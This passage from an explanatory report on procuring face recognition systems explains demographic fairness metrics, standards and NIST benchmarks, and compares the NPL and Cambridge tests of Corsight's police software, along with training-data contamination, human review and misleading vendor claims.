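| 55 | 0.83% | 0.8 points | none | 4.9 | 0.80 | No |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 55 removes more than 90% of the difference but worsens both the Gini coefficient and the comparison with the overall rate. The ratio cannot be calculated at 45 because no White woman set off a false alert at that threshold. A force that raised the threshold to 55 could therefore report that its system had become much fairer or somewhat less fair, depending on the measure it chose.

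Inaccurate systems can also score well on measures of equality between groups. Öztürk and colleagues asked general AI models that accept images to judge whether two faces belonged to the same person. At the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, Qwen2-VL-2B had an error rate of about 34%, compared with 5% for FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had trained on faces. Qwen2-VL-2B nevertheless had the better (lower) Gini coefficient across ethnic groups, 0.059 against 0.092, because it performed about equally badly for each group.

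*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single metric that can reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer can therefore set both a maximum error rate for every group and a limit on the relative difference between groups. The maximum matters because a vendor can improve every score in the tables by making the system less accurate for the group it currently treats best.

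### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), includes methods for calculating differences, ratios and the Gini coefficient, and for comparing the worst rate with the geometric mean. Öztürk and colleagues note that testers must report differences and ratios for the groups, but that the standard prescribes no single fairness score. It also sets no acceptable gap, which ISO/IEC leave to regulators and purchasing guidelines.

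The standard is stricter about planning. Before starting, the tester must write down which groups and error rates to compare, how to measure the difference and how large a difference matters. The plan must also state how many people the test needs and the risk the tester will accept of finding a difference that does not exist or missing one that does. The reporting clauses also cover the intended application, the people tested and the policy for managing thresholds.

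A vendor's claim that a test "conforms to ISO/IEC 19795-10" is therefore useful information about the test, but it doesn't show whether the groups had similar error rates. The standard may also change, as work on a revision began in January 2025, three months after publication, according to *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

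Both the standard and academic practice have had to deal with the shortcut of picking the best threshold for each group separately, which makes results look better. Linghu and colleagues discourage this because a deployed system normally has one threshold for everybody, but they add that most researchers still report accuracy with separate thresholds.

### The 25% limit for identity checks in the United States

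NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a numerical limit for services that check people's identities before opening online accounts for them. Volume SP 800-63A-4 requires performance for each demographic type to be "no more than 25% worse than the performance for the overall population". If the overall FNMR is 0.006, for example, no group's may exceed 0.0075, and if the overall FMR is 0.0001, no group's may exceed 0.000125. The service must use one fixed threshold, and the groups must cover sex, age and skin tone when these affect performance. The system as a whole must also have an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of at most 1 in 100.

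Applying the 25% rule to Corsight's four rates is only an exercise, because the rates come from a looser threshold than the guidelines allow and the guidelines don't cover police cameras. Weighting the four rates equally gives an average of 0.000825 and a limit of 0.00103. The rate for Black women, 0.0011, is just over the limit, and the rate for White men, 0.0010, is just under it. The published rates have only four decimal places, and with the most favourable rounding the rate for Black women would be less than half a percent over the limit.

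The equal weights are an assumption, since the guidelines refer to the overall population and not to the mean of the groups. Using the overall population makes the limit depend on a group's size. Suppose everyone outside a group has the same error rate. If the group makes up 5% of users, its rate can be up to 27% higher than everyone else's. If it makes up half of users, its rate can be up to 67% higher, because its own errors raise the overall rate. A group that makes up 80% of users can't exceed the limit, however high its error rate. The rule protects small minorities well, but a pensions agency could comply while its software worked badly for old people, who are most of its users. Such an agency should compare each group with an equally weighted average of the groups instead.

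A tester also has to decide which pairs of people count towards the overall FMR, and the group rates must be calculated from the same kind of pair. A sensible impostor picks a victim of the same sex and roughly the same age, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false match rates for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Random pairs would give a much lower overall rate, because algorithms seldom confuse a young man with an old woman. With four equal groups, only about a quarter of random pairs are from the same group. If an algorithm with Corsight's four rates never confused people from different groups, its overall FMR for random pairs would be about 0.0002, and all four groups, even White women, would fail the 25% rule.

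### How many comparisons each group needs

Small groups make any of these limits hard to check. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error to support an FMR of 1 in 10,000. (If the true rate is p, the probability of no errors in n comparisons is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p.) Each group needs that many comparisons. NIST divides people into five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, so testing all 50 combinations would take 1.5 million comparisons.

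Checking a 25% limit takes far more data. Suppose an algorithm has the same true FMR, 1 in 10,000, for each of four groups, and the tester runs 30,000 comparisons per group. Each group should produce three errors on average, and the limit is 3.75, so any group with four or more errors fails. By chance alone, a given group fails 35% of the time, and at least one of the four fails 82% of the time. To measure an error rate to within about 25% either way, the tester needs around 60 errors per group, which takes about 600,000 comparisons at this FMR, or about 10,000 genuine attempts at an FNMR of 0.6%.

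Comparing photographs of 246 people with one another would give more than 30,000 pairs, but each person would appear in 245 of them. If one woman looks like many of the others, or her photograph is poor, she can cause a cluster of false matches, while a different sample of 246 people might produce none.

NPL's Corsight test illustrates this problem. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times. The rates for each group imply that a single Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55, on about half of her walks, while an Asian man and a Black man set off one each. A tester can learn very little about other Black women from her walks. NPL handled this properly by calculating an error rate for each person and then averaging across people. A tester who compares everyone with everyone else can similarly estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people rather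 than pairs.

### NPL's criterion for "equitable" software

NPL calls software equitable if any statistically significant variation between groups is inconsequential for the people affected. It sets no maximum ratio or difference. A difference is significant, at the usual 5% level, if a system that treated all groups alike would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5% of tests. Software with no significant variation passes. Otherwise, NPL considers the effect in use, for example whether any group's FPIR exceeds the police guideline of 1 in 1,000.

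At threshold 55 the software recognised 94% of the 51 Black men on the watchlist and 86% of the 86 White men. NPL judged the variation not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15, and the software passed.

NPL tested whether TPIR varied across all six groups together, so its result does not show that the gap between Black and White men was insignificant. The other four groups, at 88% to 92%, diluted the contrast. Between the two groups of men alone, the gap before rounding to whole percentages is 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. This comparison is a little unfair to the software because it picks out the widest of 15 possible gaps after seeing the results. Multiplying the p-value by 15 to allow for this gives roughly 0.04, which is still just significant.

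Some of the gap between the groups may come from the place or the light rather than the software. More Black volunteers came on 28 July 2022 than on other days. NPL's cameras were at Piccadilly Circus that day, and TPIR was 93%, compared with 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July. However, a Cambridge trial of Corsight's software also found that it recognised Black people more often than White people.

How many people would a test need to detect such a gap reliably? Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of finding a significant difference if the true gap is the size they assumed. If each person walks past once and the system either recognises them or not, the number per group is

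n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recognition rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 94% and 86% the answer is about 217 people per group.

Repeated walks reduce that number, because ten attempts show much more about how well the system recognises a person than one attempt does. Given the variation between people in NPL's results, about 62 people per group would be enough to detect the 7.8-point gap. If walks by the same person were independent, 22 per group would be enough. NPL's study would therefore have been about large enough to detect this gap if NPL had planned to compare these two groups. To detect a gap half as wide, it would have needed about 250 people per group.

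The study was much too small to measure demographic differences in false alerts at threshold 55. The measured FPIR for Black women was about five times the overall rate, but a single woman accounted for all of it. None of the 82 White women set off a false alert. By the rule of three, that shows only that fewer than about 3.7% of White women would do so under the same conditions. NPL understandably found no significant difference, but that result does not establish how large any difference is.

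If a rule passes software whenever differences are not significant, software is more likely to pass when the test is small. At threshold 50, NPL found significant variation in FPIR among its 401 volunteers, ten of whom set off false alerts. With 40 volunteers, it would have expected only one such person, and would very probably have found no significant variation and judged the software equitable. NPL itself warns that a smaller group would have made real differences harder to detect. Unlike NPL, a vendor that pays for its own trial has an interest in keeping it small.

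The remedy is to require the vendor to show that the gap is small, rather than requiring the tester to show that it exists. The buyer sets the largest tolerable gap, say five percentage points of TPIR, and the software passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that limit. The interval for the gap between Black and White men runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the software would not pass. It might pass after a larger test if the true gap is small. The drawback is that a vendor whose software works equally well for all groups may have to recruit hundreds more volunteers to prove it.

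### Gaps that may be harmless in use

NPL has good reason to consider consequences as well, because a large enough test will find a statistically significant difference between almost any two groups, and many such differences affect hardly anyone. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes this case for the vendors. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate for Black women was ten times higher than for White men but still only 0.1%.

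Whether a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% is harmless depends on the number of comparisons. It could be tolerable for unlocking a phone, where a thief gets only a few tries. With a watchlist of 1,000 people, and assuming independent comparisons, an FMR of 0.1% produces a false alert for about 63% of innocent passers-by, while 0.01% produces one for about 10%. For police searches, a defence based on low rates should use the false positive identification rate (FPIR) measured with a realistic watchlist.

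Essex Police can make that defence. According to Jennings, their cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces in 76 deployments, with watchlists of about 2,000 people on average, and produced four known false alerts. Even if all four had involved members of a group that made up only 2% of passers-by, that group's false alert rate would have been about 1 in 13,000, well within the police guideline. On this evidence, a demographic difference in false alerts is a minor problem at the current scale and threshold. It would matter more if police scanned a hundred times as many faces or lowered the threshold.

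The defence does not cover differences in TPIR. If cameras recognise wanted Black men more often than wanted White men, police will catch a larger share of the Black men than of the White men, however rare false alerts are. NPL generally treats missed identifications as less serious for the people concerned than false alerts, which is reasonable for any one person. A buyer may still object to uneven law enforcement, and would then need a limit on TPIR differences too.

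### Many tests, many chances to be wrong

NPL reports eight significance tests at each of two thresholds, 55 and 40. They compare TPIR and FPIR by sex, by ethnicity, by the two combined, and by age. If the software performed equally well for every group and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of the eight was significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides that level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.006.

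NPL made no such correction. At threshold 40, five of the eight tests were significant. All four FPIR tests, with p-values of 0.003 or less, would remain significant after the correction, but the TPIR difference between ethnic groups, with a p-value of 0.043, would not. At threshold 55, none of the tests was significant even without it.

A correction for multiple comparisons makes a fairness test easier for the vendor's software to pass, because fewer differences count as significant. In a drug trial, the same correction works against the company by making it harder to claim an effect that is only luck. NPL gives a similar reason for caution, that stricter significance levels can hide real differences. The buyer can avoid most of the problem by choosing a few decisive comparisons before the test, such as each group's FPIR against the limit, and having the tester publish the others without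 a verdict.

### NIST's current results

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that new algorithms took the lead on several benchmarks in NIST's September 2026 results, but differences between demographic groups persisted.

NIST tests each algorithm at a fixed threshold and reports several measures of how error rates differ between groups, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, the ratios of the worst rate to the arithmetic and geometric means, and the Gini coefficient. For false matches, it also compares particular groups, such as people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe, women with men, and people aged 65 and over with people aged about 20 to 35. This lets a buyer look up the groups that matter locally.

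NIST attributes false matches and false non-matches to different causes, so the remedies differ too. False non-matches depend strongly on the picture. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or pale skin overexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can narrow those gaps. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from certain groups. This may be because those groups were scarce in the training data. Better lighting won't fix this, so the buyer needs a different algorithm or a stricter threshold.

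In a 1:N search, the difference between groups also depends on who is in the database. If a watchlist contained 4,000 Black men and 500 White women, an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million within every group, and no false matches between groups, would wrongly flag Black men eight times as often as White women. NPL used roughly equal numbers of photographs for its six groups, but a real watchlist probably won't be so balanced. A requirement for 1:N systems should therefore specify the composition of the test database.

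### Who counts as a group

Comparing groups only by race or only by sex can hide a difference that affects a smaller group. If a tester combines the four Corsight rates by race, giving men and women equal weight, the FMR is 0.00075 for White people and 0.0009 for Black people, a ratio of 1.2. Combining the rates by sex gives 0.00085 for men and 0.0008 for women. Both comparisons pass the 25% rule, but Black women fail it when assessed as a separate group. The NIST guidelines list sex, age and skin tone but do not expressly require combinations of them, so a buyer who wants results for combinations should ask for them.

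Some groups are missing from test results. The four Corsight rates include no Asian people and no breakdown by age, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists East Asians and older people among those for whom face recognition is known to make more errors. NPL chose Asian, Black and White people because they are the largest groups in the national population and in arrest records. Its Asian group covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, with no separate result for East Asians. It also recruited 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, too few to produce useful rates for them. Each additional group makes the test more expensive, so buyers have to choose which to include. They should start with the people the system will be used on and those whom earlier tests found at risk.

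Demographic labels also introduce error. NPL asked people to state their own ethnicity. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST had race labels only for mugshots and used country of birth for other images. It restricted that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Country of birth is a fair substitute for race in those countries, but would be a poor one in London. The 25% rule uses skin tone, which can vary widely among people of the same ethnicity.

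ISO/IEC advise against guessing someone's demographic group from the photograph under test. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the guessed group and the similarity score, making them appear linked when they are not. The tester should record the group when taking the picture, and sex must come from the person's own statement or a DNA test. Researchers who reuse old collections often can't follow this advice. Linghu and colleagues found several people listed under more than one ethnicity in Racial Faces in the Wild, a collection widely used to measure bias, and had to correct the labels before they could start.

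## Benchmark tests, staged trials and tests in the field

Once a buyer has set limits on error rates and on gaps between groups, it needs a test to measure those rates and gaps. The kind of test can change the result far more than the choice between leading products. The National Physical Laboratory measured a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, while University of Cambridge researchers measured 50.7% at the same threshold.

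| Kind of test | What a tester can establish | Main cost | When to require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology evaluation | How algorithms compare on the same pictures, including at very low false match rates | Collecting the pictures, after which each extra algorithm is cheap | For every purchase, to draw up a shortlist |
| Scenario evaluation | Whether camera, instructions and software work together for people whose identity the tester knows | Recruiting people and running a site, again for each product | When users have to cooperate with a device, or when people may try to fool it |
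| Operational evaluation | How the system performs in its real light, with its real crowds and staff | Staff time, and the consequences of mistakes for the public | Before wide use of a system whose errors can seriously harm people |

### How NIST runs its benchmark

Developers who enter NIST's face recognition evaluation (FRTE) submit a software library that works with an interface NIST specifies. The main image set in NIST's 1:N test contained 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, and smaller sets contained 3.2 million webcam images and 200,000 side views (NIST, 2020). NIST doesn't share any of these images. Companies, research institutions and universities may take part, but NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries, so a developer can't hide a poor result. Singal (2026), in *DHS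 puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security plans to name vendors in the next round of its recurring tests of selfie matching and fake detection.

FRTE has no pass mark, but Singal reports that newcomers to the 1:N test must meet a 1:1 entry threshold that NIST set in October 2026. NIST (2019) already required developers to show high accuracy in the 1:1 test first. A buyer shouldn't treat meeting the threshold as certification, because an algorithm can compare two pictures well and still produce too many false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000.

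The ranking of the leading algorithms depends on the type of image. In the July 2025 results of the 1:1 test, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, QazSmartVision led several categories, but Viante came first on visa photographs with the head turned by 45 degrees or more, and Paravision came second on mugshots. Vendors advertise the categories that suit them. Innovatrics highlights its results for matching webcam images to mugshots and for visa and border photographs, while IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the 1:N test as a whole. New entrants can also change the ranking quickly. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, describes how TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the 1:N leaderboard that September.

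A rule that only the top ten algorithms qualify would exclude good products over trivial differences in accuracy, especially as those differences are narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). Suppose one algorithm misses 0.10% of the people it should find and another misses 0.12%. The second would miss two more people in 10,000 searches. The drop in true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 93% to 84% that NPL found between two of its filming days would add 900 misses over the same number of searches. The buyer should choose the NIST dataset closest to its own use and set an error limit on it, regardless of rank.

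No set of mugshots closely matches what police cameras record. In Policing Insight, researchers argue for the technology on the grounds that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard all miss fewer than 1% of people with false positives held at 0.3%. But Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police, who supports live face recognition, calls NIST's testing helpful but limited because it leaves out operational scenarios, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. NIST also runs a separate test on video, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), which developers can enter free of charge. A police buyer should ask for those results as well, though they come from cameras other than the buyer's own.

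### Test pictures the developer has already used

A benchmark result can also overstate an algorithm's accuracy because the algorithm was trained on faces that are also in the test. Developers train algorithms on huge collections of photographs, many of them of celebrities and taken from the web, and researchers have built public test collections from similar material.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured the effect. They first checked whether people in IJB-C, a widely used public test collection, also appeared in WebFace42M, a training collection of about two million people. WebFace42M's creators had tried to remove the overlap, but the researchers' software flagged 14.3% of the 3,531 people in IJB-C as also appearing in WebFace42M. A manual check of 100 of those flagged confirmed about 69%, which implies that roughly one in ten people in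 IJB-C are in both collections.

The main experiment used MS1MV3, a collection with much more overlap, in which the researchers flagged 88.6% of the people. They left the algorithm unchanged, removed the flagged people from the test and measured the FNMR again.

| FMR at which the tester sets the threshold | Increase in FNMR after removing the overlapping people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 times |
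| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.9 times |

Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The difference comes from how testers set thresholds. To reach an FMR of one in a million, a tester sets the threshold so that only the most similar one in a million pairs of strangers score above it. If those pairs are in the training data, the algorithm has learned to give them lower scores. The threshold then comes out too low, so the algorithm rejects hardly any genuine users and its FNMR looks excellent. With new faces, the same threshold would accept more than one in a million impostors.

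If a vendor's contaminated test gave an FNMR of 0.2%, a 13.9-fold correction would raise it to about 2.8%, or 2,800 rejected travellers per 100,000 instead of 200. That is close to a worst case, because few tests have as much overlap as MS1MV3. But the inflation also differed between algorithms, and Dai and colleagues found that it changed the apparent margin between two of them by half. A contaminated test can therefore mislead even a buyer who only wants to know which product is better.

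NIST withholds its test pictures from developers, which largely prevents them from training on those pictures. A few people may still appear in both NIST's files and a developer's training data, though this is less likely for people in mugshots than for film stars. Developers can also submit successive versions and keep whichever scores best, which gradually fits their products to the hidden pictures. A government that builds its own test set should withhold the pictures from every vendor and add new ones from time to time.

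### Two tests of Corsight at threshold 55

NPL's result came from stored video with an unusually good record of who was in it. The police filmed it during five live deployments in July and August 2022, originally to test an algorithm from another vendor, NEC. The 401 recruits mingled with the crowd and walked past two cameras, usually ten times each. Staff logged each walk by scanning a barcode on the recruit's badge, which gave 3,988 chances of recognition. The police asked the recruits to walk normally, not to bunch together and not to look down at their phones, but let them wear sunhats and sunglasses. NPL later replayed the video through Corsight's Apollo 4 software. NPL classes the study as a technology evaluation, even though the video came from real streets.

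In the Cambridge trial, Matt Bland, a criminologist, and Jacob Verrey tested the working system by sending 188 actors past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the cameras were on marked police vans during active deployments and that the system misidentified six people. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) as 50.7% at threshold 55.

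The two results are 39 percentage points apart, far too much to be due to chance. Even if only half of the actors were on the watchlist and each counted once, the margin of error on the Cambridge figure would be about 10 points either way. Watchlist size can't explain the gap either, because a longer list gives the software more opportunities to pick the wrong person, and NPL used 180,000 photographs while Essex Police usually use about 2,000.

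The two studies may have tested different versions of the software. In their account of the studies, Essex Police do not name the version used in the Chelmsford trial, but they say that the supplier worked on the software after the Cambridge results and later reported reducing the disparities between groups. If NPL received a newer version, part of the gap could be a real improvement. This is conjecture, and settling it would require running both versions on the same video.

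The two teams used different cameras on different streets, and Essex Police say both studies showed that the surroundings affect recognition. NPL's daily results give an idea of how much.

| Day and place in 2022 | Recruits | Passers-by per hour (estimate) | TPIR at threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street, London | 71 | 3,400 | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street, London | 60 | 4,400 | 91% |
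| 16 July, Oxford Street, London | 89 | 4,800 | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus, London | 136 | 4,000 | 93% |
| 13 August, Queen Street, Cardiff | 45 | 1,600 | 91% |

The range from 84% to 93% is statistically significant, although some of it may be because the recruits were different each day. The 9-point range is also only about a quarter of the gap between the two studies. But all five days were bright and sunny, so NPL's figures don't show how well the software works in weak winter light. Poor light in Chelmsford could have lowered the rate by much more than 9 points, but this too is a guess.

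Crowding looks like a weaker explanation. In NPL's test, the lowest TPIR came on the quietest of the three Oxford Street days, and Chelmsford is unlikely to be busier than Oxford Street. The actors could still have blocked the camera's view of one another if they walked close together.

The watchlist photographs in NPL's test were close to ideal. A photographer took them in even light on the same day as the walks, and the subjects wore no glasses. Police watchlists often contain custody photographs that are years old, and NIST lists long-term ageing among the main causes of the errors that remain in good algorithms. NPL's 89% is therefore probably too high for a real watchlist. Whether this explains the Cambridge result depends on which photographs of the actors the researchers used. Essex Police found poor images on their own watchlists, according to the Essex Centre for Data Analytics'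 *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), but they blamed those images for false alerts, which are a different problem from missed people.

The supplier has since made the system reject watchlist images with too few pixels. However, quality checks can also reject usable photographs. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports tests in which poor quality scores did not always predict a failed match.

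The last possible explanation is that the teams counted missed chances differently. NPL counted a walk as a miss if the software detected no face, but it had briefed the recruits to pass through the cameras' field of view. It says it focused on faces the system processed, not on people who avoid showing theirs. If actors in Chelmsford walked past the edge of the picture or turned away, and the researchers counted those walks, TPIR would fall even if the algorithm was just as good. For example, if the software recognised 89% of the faces the cameras captured properly, an overall TPIR of 50.7% would mean that the cameras got a proper view on only 57% of walks.

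Failure to capture usable faces seems the most likely large contributor, because it could produce a gap of this size more easily than any of the other causes, but this is unproven. The Essex ethics committee sensibly suggested that the force bring NPL and Cambridge together to find an explanation, and advised it not to ignore either study.

Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised Essex Police that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find another 1.7% of people and raise false alarms by 0.23 percentage points, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile. Those figures come from NPL's video, where nearly all genuine matches scored well above 55. In Chelmsford about half scored below 55, and many of those may have been only just below it. If so, a lower threshold could find far more wanted people than NPL's figures suggest. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge researchers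 recommended a lower threshold, but the force stayed at 55.

### What police can learn from live use

Ordinary deployments are the most realistic test, but police usually can't calculate TPIR from them. According to ecda, Essex Police told the committee that they could not determine whom the algorithm had missed because the system deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds.

Sixteen deployments listed on the Essex Police website in 2026 produced 145 alerts from about 281,000 faces, and the force classed every alert as correct. This is strong evidence that false alerts are rare. If the faces were independent, the true rate is probably below 1 in 90,000 by the rule of three. But the published record would be the same whether the cameras missed about 18 wanted people, as they would with a true-positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%, or about 141, as they would with a TPIR of 50.7%.

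Even the false alert rate depends on a reliable count of faces. The website reports four false alerts from 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces scanned", which is about 1 in 27,000. The force's equality assessment gives 2.6 million faces for the same deployments, or 1 in 650,000. The lower count is probably a mistake, because it would mean only about 1,400 faces per deployment, compared with nearly 18,000 in the sixteen recent ones.

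Outside observers can improve a field test. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex academics watched six Metropolitan Police trials in 2019 and found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct. The force had commissioned their report but attacked it. A field test's design should also be able to answer the test's question. South Wales Police ran 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020, but Computer Weekly reports that the Cardiff University evaluators were "unable to quantify what, if any, impact" the trials had on crime prevention.

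A live trial can harm members of the public, because a false alert can lead police to stop them. Karen Yeung, a law professor who co-wrote the study behind the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, warns of "huge capacity for misuse and overreach". Police can avoid much of this harm by planting recruits in the crowd, as NPL and Cambridge did, and by not acting on alerts from the test watchlist. The tester then knows who walked past and can measure TPIR.

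The international rules for operational tests may soon change. In *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing*, Burt (2026) reports that a standards committee has released a new working draft for comment.

### The person who checks the match

A test of the software alone leaves out the officer or clerk who decides whether to accept a match. NPL expressly excluded this step from its Corsight study. Vendors and police often rely on human review to catch the remaining errors, and NIST found that review was indispensable for at least 5% of images. In those searches, the right person often ranked first, but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

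Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people spot false matches. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and looked for pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. They sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each could pass, and chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band. They analysed the answers of 801 of the 814 volunteers who agreed to take part. Each volunteer saw twelve pairs on a tablet, nine of different people and three of the same person, and rated how sure they were of their answers.

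The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict band and 21% in the strictest. A strict threshold removes the errors that are easy to spot, so the false matches that remain are between different people who look very alike. The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. A reviewer who catches false matches may therefore also reject many correct ones.

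A stricter threshold still leaves fewer false matches after human review. In a million comparisons between strangers, an algorithm with an FMR of 1 in 1,000 makes 1,000 false matches, and at these rates the volunteers would accept roughly 90 of them. With an FMR of 1 in 100,000 it makes 10, and they would accept about two. But the result undermines the claim that a human check makes the last few errors harmless. Wilding and Booth mention that police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with someone else.

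The volunteers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms themselves were about equally accurate. Two products with the same NIST results may therefore perform differently once people review their matches.

These volunteers were untrained, and trained examiners would probably do better. The researchers also chose unusually hard pairs. In other ways, the task was easier than police work. All the photographs were good, and the volunteers did not know the algorithm's decision, whereas an officer sees an alert and may be inclined to trust it. There were also nine pairs of different people to three matching pairs, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". A buyer should therefore test its own staff on false matches from the product it plans to buy, rather than copy the 21% into its risk assessment.

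### Which tests to require, and in what order

Cheap tests should come first, because they eliminate weak products before anyone pays for participants and cameras. Passing a cheap test only qualifies a product for the next test, though the buyer can stop testing early where the possible harm is small.

| Purchase | Example | Tests, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A face scanner at an office door for 200 employees, with a guard nearby | Published NIST 1:1 results, then a week's trial at the door, including attempts with printed photographs and phone screens |
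| Medium | An online face check for benefit claimants | NIST 1:1 results on similar pictures, a test on withheld images, a staged trial with claimants and fakes, then a limited launch |
| High-stakes | Live police cameras | NIST results, replayed street video, recruits at the real sites, a test of the reviewing officers, then limited live use |

The trial at the office door already tests the scanner where it will be used, so a separate operational evaluation would waste money. The buyer should count every employee the scanner rejects, including those whose faces it can't capture. If the door protects something valuable, the purchase belongs in a higher row.

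The benefits agency needs a staged trial because a benchmark doesn't show whether a 75-year-old with an old phone can take a usable selfie. By the rule of three, supporting an FNMR below 1% takes about 300 independent attempts without an error, and supporting an APCER below 3% for one type of fake takes 100 attempts with that type, all detected. If the product makes any errors, the trial needs more attempts. During the limited launch, claimants should have another way to prove their identity, so that a rejection may delay them but doesn't make them lose their benefits.

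A police force should replay street video with a watchlist at least as long as the one it plans to use, then have recruits walk past its own cameras among the public at its own sites. On NPL's test day in Cardiff, 45 people were enough to measure TPIR to within about 4 percentage points either way. But NPL's results varied so much between days that testing 50 people on each of five days would be far more useful than testing 250 on one. At least one day should be in winter, and one should run into the evening if the force plans to use the cameras after dark. The watchlist should include older custody photographs of the recruits or, where none exist, ordinary photographs from several years ago.

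The force should also film the recruits' walks, with their consent, and give the video to the laboratory that ran the replay. If the same software recognises far fewer people in this video than in the laboratory's own footage, the image quality is the cause, and better cameras or lighting may help. If the laboratory recognises people in the video whom the vans missed, the fault is in the vans' equipment or settings. Meanwhile, the reviewing officers should judge a mix of true and false matches from the same product without knowing how many are false. The force should resolve any large gap between the laboratory and street results before it starts to act on alerts.

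## Test results supplied by the vendor

Recruiting volunteers and filming streets for a test takes months, so buyers often start with the vendor's test results, and some never get any others. When Essex Police bought live face recognition in 2024, Britain had no agreed national standard for it and no compulsory test. Each force therefore had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get details of independent tests from its supplier, according to Jennings, the detective superintendent who wrote Essex's equality assessment. A county force also employs few people who can judge a biometric test, and it would struggle to run one on the scale of NPL's.

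The vendor already has test results, often from an independent laboratory, and dozens of police forces would waste money repeating the same test. But the vendor chooses which results to hand over, so it can mislead a buyer without stating a false number. The statements below are invented, but each could be true.

| The vendor's statement | The problem |
|---|---|
| "Our algorithm came third in a NIST test." | The test took place three years ago, and the product on sale contains a different version. |
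| "Our false match rate is 1 in 100,000." | That is a 1:1 rate. With a watchlist of 2,000 people, the system would flag about one innocent passer-by in 50. |
| "We recognise 99.8% of people." | The people were volunteers who wanted the camera to recognise them. |
| "Our error rates for Black and White men are equal." | The vendor has left out women, older people and everyone of another ethnicity. |
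| "A threshold of 0.6 is fair to all groups." | A laboratory established this for another company's algorithm. |
| "We hold an ISO 42001 certificate." | The certificate concerns the company's management and contains no error rates. |

### The figures Essex Police received

Essex Police chose its system between January and July 2024 and began using it that August. It bought the system from Digital Barriers, which supplies Corsight's software. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies in Britain to consider whether their policies could discriminate, so the force asked for independent tests of bias. It received results from two American tests from 2022, one by NIST and one by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and listed both as evidence for that duty.

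The "bias differential" of 0.0006 comes from NIST's false match rates for White and Black men and women. The supplier described it as the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested, but NIST's website contained nothing to support that claim, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* (May 2025). NIST does publish the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates across groups. Corsight's algorithm scored 113 and ranked 22nd, while the top-ranked algorithm, from Idemia, scored 5.

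The supplier's four rates give a ratio of only 2.2. Both ratios can be correct, because NIST compares 50 groups, and the extremes among 50 groups are usually further apart than among four. But Idemia's algorithm had a ratio of 5 in the same NIST comparison, so the choice of measure can't fully explain Corsight's 113. Essex Police would have had good reason to ask why the supplier had sent rates for only four groups.

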